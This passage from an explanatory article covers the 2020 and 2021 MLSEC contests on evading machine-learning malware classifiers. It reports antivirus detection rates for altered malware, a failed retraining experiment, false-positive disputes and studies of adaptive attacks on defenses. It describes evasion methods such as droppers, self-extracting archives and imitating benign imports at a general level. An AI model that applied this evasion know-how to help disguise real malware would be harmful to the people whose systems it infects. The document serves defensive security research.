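After the contest, the organizers and the Paraná team both tested commercial antivirus products on the altered malware. Some products missed it, but many detected it. The Paraná team also tried to fix its own classifier by retraining it on evasive files. The retrained version detected all of the team's altered malware but also flagged most of the harmless programs in the test.

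### Antivirus products on VirusTotal

Both tests used VirusTotal, which lists each antivirus engine's verdict on an uploaded file. Balazs uploaded the first ten contest samples, then three altered versions of each. CUJO AI gives the average share of engines that flagged them:

| Version | Average detection | Change from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 79% | |
| Winners' version | 62% | −17 points |
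| Meaningless sections added | 65% | −14 points |
| Self-extracting archive | 53% | −26 points |

The winners' files had evaded all three contest classifiers, but on average most of the antivirus engines still detected them. They evaded detection only slightly better than the files with meaningless sections, and with ten samples the three-point difference could easily be chance. An ordinary self-extracting archive evaded detection better than either. Much of the drop in detections may therefore have little to do with machine learning. The originals had already circulated, so antivirus companies had had time to write signatures for them, and even a crude change to a file can break a signature. Some engines missed the original but flagged the winners' version.

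These percentages don't measure the protection a user gets, because VirusTotal shows an engine's verdict on a file, while a product installed on a computer has further chances to stop an attack. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, as far as outsiders can infer it: signatures first, then machine learning on the file's contents, and finally an analysis of what the program does when it runs. A self-extracting archive may hide malware from the first two layers, but it has to unpack the malware to launch it, and the last layer may catch it then. Balazs presented the archive as a way to confuse products that only examine files statically, such as those at a network gateway. Vendors may also set up their engines on VirusTotal differently from the products they sell, and a verdict can change with the next update.

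Ceschin and colleagues on the Paraná team ran the same kind of comparison on all 50 samples. Detection fell for the altered versions, although they weren't designed to evade antivirus products. The team looked more closely at five products whose makers advertise machine learning, using the samples whose alteration had affected detection least and most. All five products detected both originals. Only two still detected the least affected sample after alteration, and one of those, from CrowdStrike, reported 60% confidence instead of 100%. Only Elastic's product detected the altered version of the most affected sample, although it had missed the other altered sample.

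Antivirus engines that still flagged the altered files were probably often recognizing the dropper rather than the malware inside it. Antivirus labels put the originals in 30 malware families but the altered versions in only 19. Twenty of the 50 altered files were labeled razy, a family that the team says often arrives in droppers.

Ceschin and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in detection: hiding the malware from the contest classifiers also hid it from ordinary scanners, and the products' own machine-learning models reacted to the dropper's features. The VirusTotal results cannot separate the two effects.

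### Training on evasive files

The obvious remedy for evasion is to retrain the classifier with evasive files labeled as malware. Ceschin and colleagues tried this with needforspeed, training a second version on the same Ember data plus the 594 evasive files from the 2019 contest. They then tested both classifiers on the 50 original samples from 2020, their own altered versions of those samples, and applications from a clean copy of Windows.

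| Training data | Original malware missed | Altered malware missed | Windows applications flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ember only | 0% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Ember and 594 evasive files | 0% | 0% | 78.54% |

The retrained classifier missed no malware, but it raised too many false alarms to be usable. If it blocked the files it flagged, much of Windows would stop working. A company that scanned 100,000 benign files like these would get about 78,500 false alarms, compared with at most 1,000 under the contest's limit.

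Even detecting all 50 altered samples is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that flagged 78.54% of all files at random would catch about 39 of them. The samples also shared nearly the same carrier program, so a classifier that mostly examines headers and imports would tend to classify them all the same way, which made the experiment close to 50 tests of a single file.

Ceschin and colleagues conclude that their altered files are very hard to distinguish from benign software because both have the same features. This is plausible for needforspeed, because the team copied the carrier's imports from a Windows program. A classifier that used other features might have found a difference.

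The 80% threshold may have made the result worse. If the retrained version kept it, a Windows program whose benign probability fell from 95% to 75% would have become a false positive. The team could have lowered the threshold until false positives were back at 1% and then counted how many altered files the new model caught. Its paper doesn't report this comparison, so it is unclear whether retraining made the model better at recognizing evasive files or mainly made it flag more files of every kind.

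The experiment shows only that this model became unusable after training on these 594 files, apparently with no adjustment afterwards. Later studies of training on evasive files have had better results. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) set their thresholds for false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. They used an automated attack that reroutes parts of a program's code without changing what the program does. They tested it on malware that the detector had caught in its original form, and it succeeded on 13% of the files. Retraining the detector on evasive versions of recent malware reduced this to 5% and lowered detection of unaltered malware by at most four percentage points.

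When Li and colleagues also replaced the older malware in the training data with evasive versions, the attack's success rate fell slightly further, to 3%, but detection of unaltered malware dropped by 32 to 44 percentage points. A different attack, which altered the model's numerical inputs directly, succeeded every time against both retrained detectors. Real attackers would have less freedom because they must produce a working program, but the result still shows that protection against one attack may not carry over to another.

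False alarms remain a problem, though sometimes a much smaller one than in the Paraná experiment. In tests on Android malware, *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) reported false positive rates of 6.45% and 7.86% for two detectors trained to resist evasion, both too high to pass the contest's entry test.

### The dispute over Windows system files

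The Paraná team also complained about false positives in the contest itself. According to SECRET, the models were so biased toward detecting malware that they mislabeled most benign files from the Windows system folder. The team called such classifiers impractical and asked the organizers to measure false positives at every stage of future contests. Yet all three classifiers had met the 1% false-positive limit on the organizers' hidden files.

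SECRET gives no figures and doesn't name the models. The complaint hardly fits needforspeed, which flagged 0.1% of the Windows applications in the team's experiment. Ember flagged none of the Windows files that the team tried in 2019, although the 2020 version may have behaved differently. The team therefore probably meant PEberus, though it may also have been thinking of the two neural networks from 2019, which had flagged most of the Windows files.

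Both sides could be right if they used different benign files. Suppose the hidden set had 10,000 benign files, only 50 of them from the Windows system folder. A classifier that wrongly flagged 40 of those 50 and 20 of the other 9,950 would have a false positive rate of 0.6% and pass the test. On the system folder alone, its rate would be 80%. The organizers have not said what their hidden set contained, so this explanation is only a possibility.

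The timing of the test could also matter, at least for PEberus. The organizers tested the classifiers before the attacks began, when PEberus's memory of detected files held nothing from the attackers. During the contest, that memory filled up with altered malware, some of it built to look like Windows programs, so harmless Windows programs might have started to match. Nobody has reported that this happened, but a single test at the start would have missed it, which is a good argument for the team's proposal.

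A 1% limit is also looser than many malware detection tasks allow. Joyce and colleagues note that many need false positive rates below 0.1%, and that comparing classifiers at such rates takes large test sets. On 1,000 benign files, a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would make one mistake on average, but could make none or three by chance.

### Attackers who study the defense

PEberus let through far fewer altered files than the other classifiers, but that result depends on who attacked it. Its own developers wrote that most attackers relied on their expertise and did not attack the learning models systematically. Research on image classifiers, some of it from before the contest, shows why the lack of systematic attacks matters.

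In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues distinguish static attackers, who use standard methods and don't know what defenses are in place, from adaptive attackers, who know the defense and design the attack around it. One defense they examined makes two simplified copies of each image, one with fewer colors and one with smoothed pixels, and flags the image if the classifier's outputs for the original and the copies differ too much. Against static attackers, its inventors had reported 99.74% accuracy at separating altered images from normal ones. The defense failed when He, Wei and colleagues wrote an attack that took the copies into account.

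They also combined three detectors that other researchers had developed separately. An adaptive attacker could fool all three at once with hardly more distortion than it took to fool the strongest one alone.

Testing a defense against a tailored attack is not enough if the attack is poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defenses, though the inventors of nearly all of them had tested them against attacks meant to be adaptive. One defense combined four measurements with a separate detection step. Only one measurement had much influence on the outcome, so the researchers concentrated on it. They got past the detection step by imitating the scores of normal images, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 1%.

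Those attackers had full access to the models and could change pixels without breaking anything, whereas the contestants saw only PEberus's verdicts and had to keep the malware working. Any one part of PEberus can flag a file as malware, so defeating only the most influential part would not be enough. The image studies therefore don't predict how PEberus would fare against an expert with a copy of it, but they do show that close study can reveal weaknesses in a defense that had looked excellent.

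There is some evidence of this in the contest too. The Paraná team used PEberus's verdicts to work out why it was detecting their droppers, and produced most of the evasions against it. The overall evasion rate was therefore low mostly because other attackers never found that weakness. More recently, Ponte and colleagues built a complete, multilayered Windows malware detector and found that attackers who knew more about it produced more effective evasive files. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of PEberus.

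### The 2021 contest

The organizers ran the competition again in 2021. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) says that they again required a false positive rate below 1% on a hidden set, and it doesn't mention measuring the rate at later stages. Six classifiers from contestants qualified, up from two, and registrations doubled to more than 120. The organizers added a track for evading phishing detectors so that people with little experience of Windows malware could take part. They also offered a bonus prize for a competitive attack that could be automated with Counterfit, a tool for testing the security of AI systems.

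For the first time, nobody got a perfect score against the malware classifiers. The leading contestants each got between 25 and 32 samples past all the classifiers. Ceschin and Botacin won both malware tracks, and Mosquera came second in both. The organizers say these contestants had a slight edge as attackers because they knew their own classifiers.

CUJO AI also reports that attackers evaded the best classifiers less than 0.2% of the time, across almost 90,000 submissions. This 2021 rate isn't directly comparable with PEberus's 23% in 2020, because it seems to be a share of all submissions, while the 23% is a share of validated attack samples only. A classifier could have missed well over 100 of the 90,000 files and still stayed under 0.2%, whereas PEberus missed 65 in total.

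### Where the classifiers stand now

In the broadest recent comparison, *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), boosted trees with Ember's features were the most robust of 30 static detectors trained on the same files. The researchers set the thresholds of six detectors, including Ember and MalConv, for a 1% false positive rate. The other 24 had mathematical guarantees against small changes, and the researchers left their thresholds alone because adjusting them might have interfered with those guarantees. They then attacked the detectors with automated programs that rewrote part of a file's header or inserted new content, using up to 500 queries per file. The robustness score is the detection rate averaged over larger and larger alterations, so a detector that caught everything would score 1. Ember scored 0.80, while MalConv, which was almost as accurate on unaltered files, scored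 only 0.18.

This result is surprising because Ember came last in 2020, when 94% of the validated attack samples got past it. But the contestants had their own copies of Ember and could use droppers, while the benchmark's attacks kept the original program and changed or added content. Ember was also compared with different detectors, since all the others in the benchmark were neural networks that worked from the file's bytes. The researchers did not include PEberus. They also left out detectors trained on evasive files, because the fastest published method had needed 5.7 days of training on less than half as much data.

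Newer classifiers seem to be harder to evade. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports that none of the attack programs the researchers tried could evade classifiers more advanced than the 2018 version of Ember within reasonable limits on time and file size. Commercial antivirus products, especially the leading ones, were also harder to evade than Ember. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Ember, because the researchers used its scores to choose the best altered files. They did not check whether the altered files still worked, so some of the successes against Ember may be files that MLSEC would have rejected.
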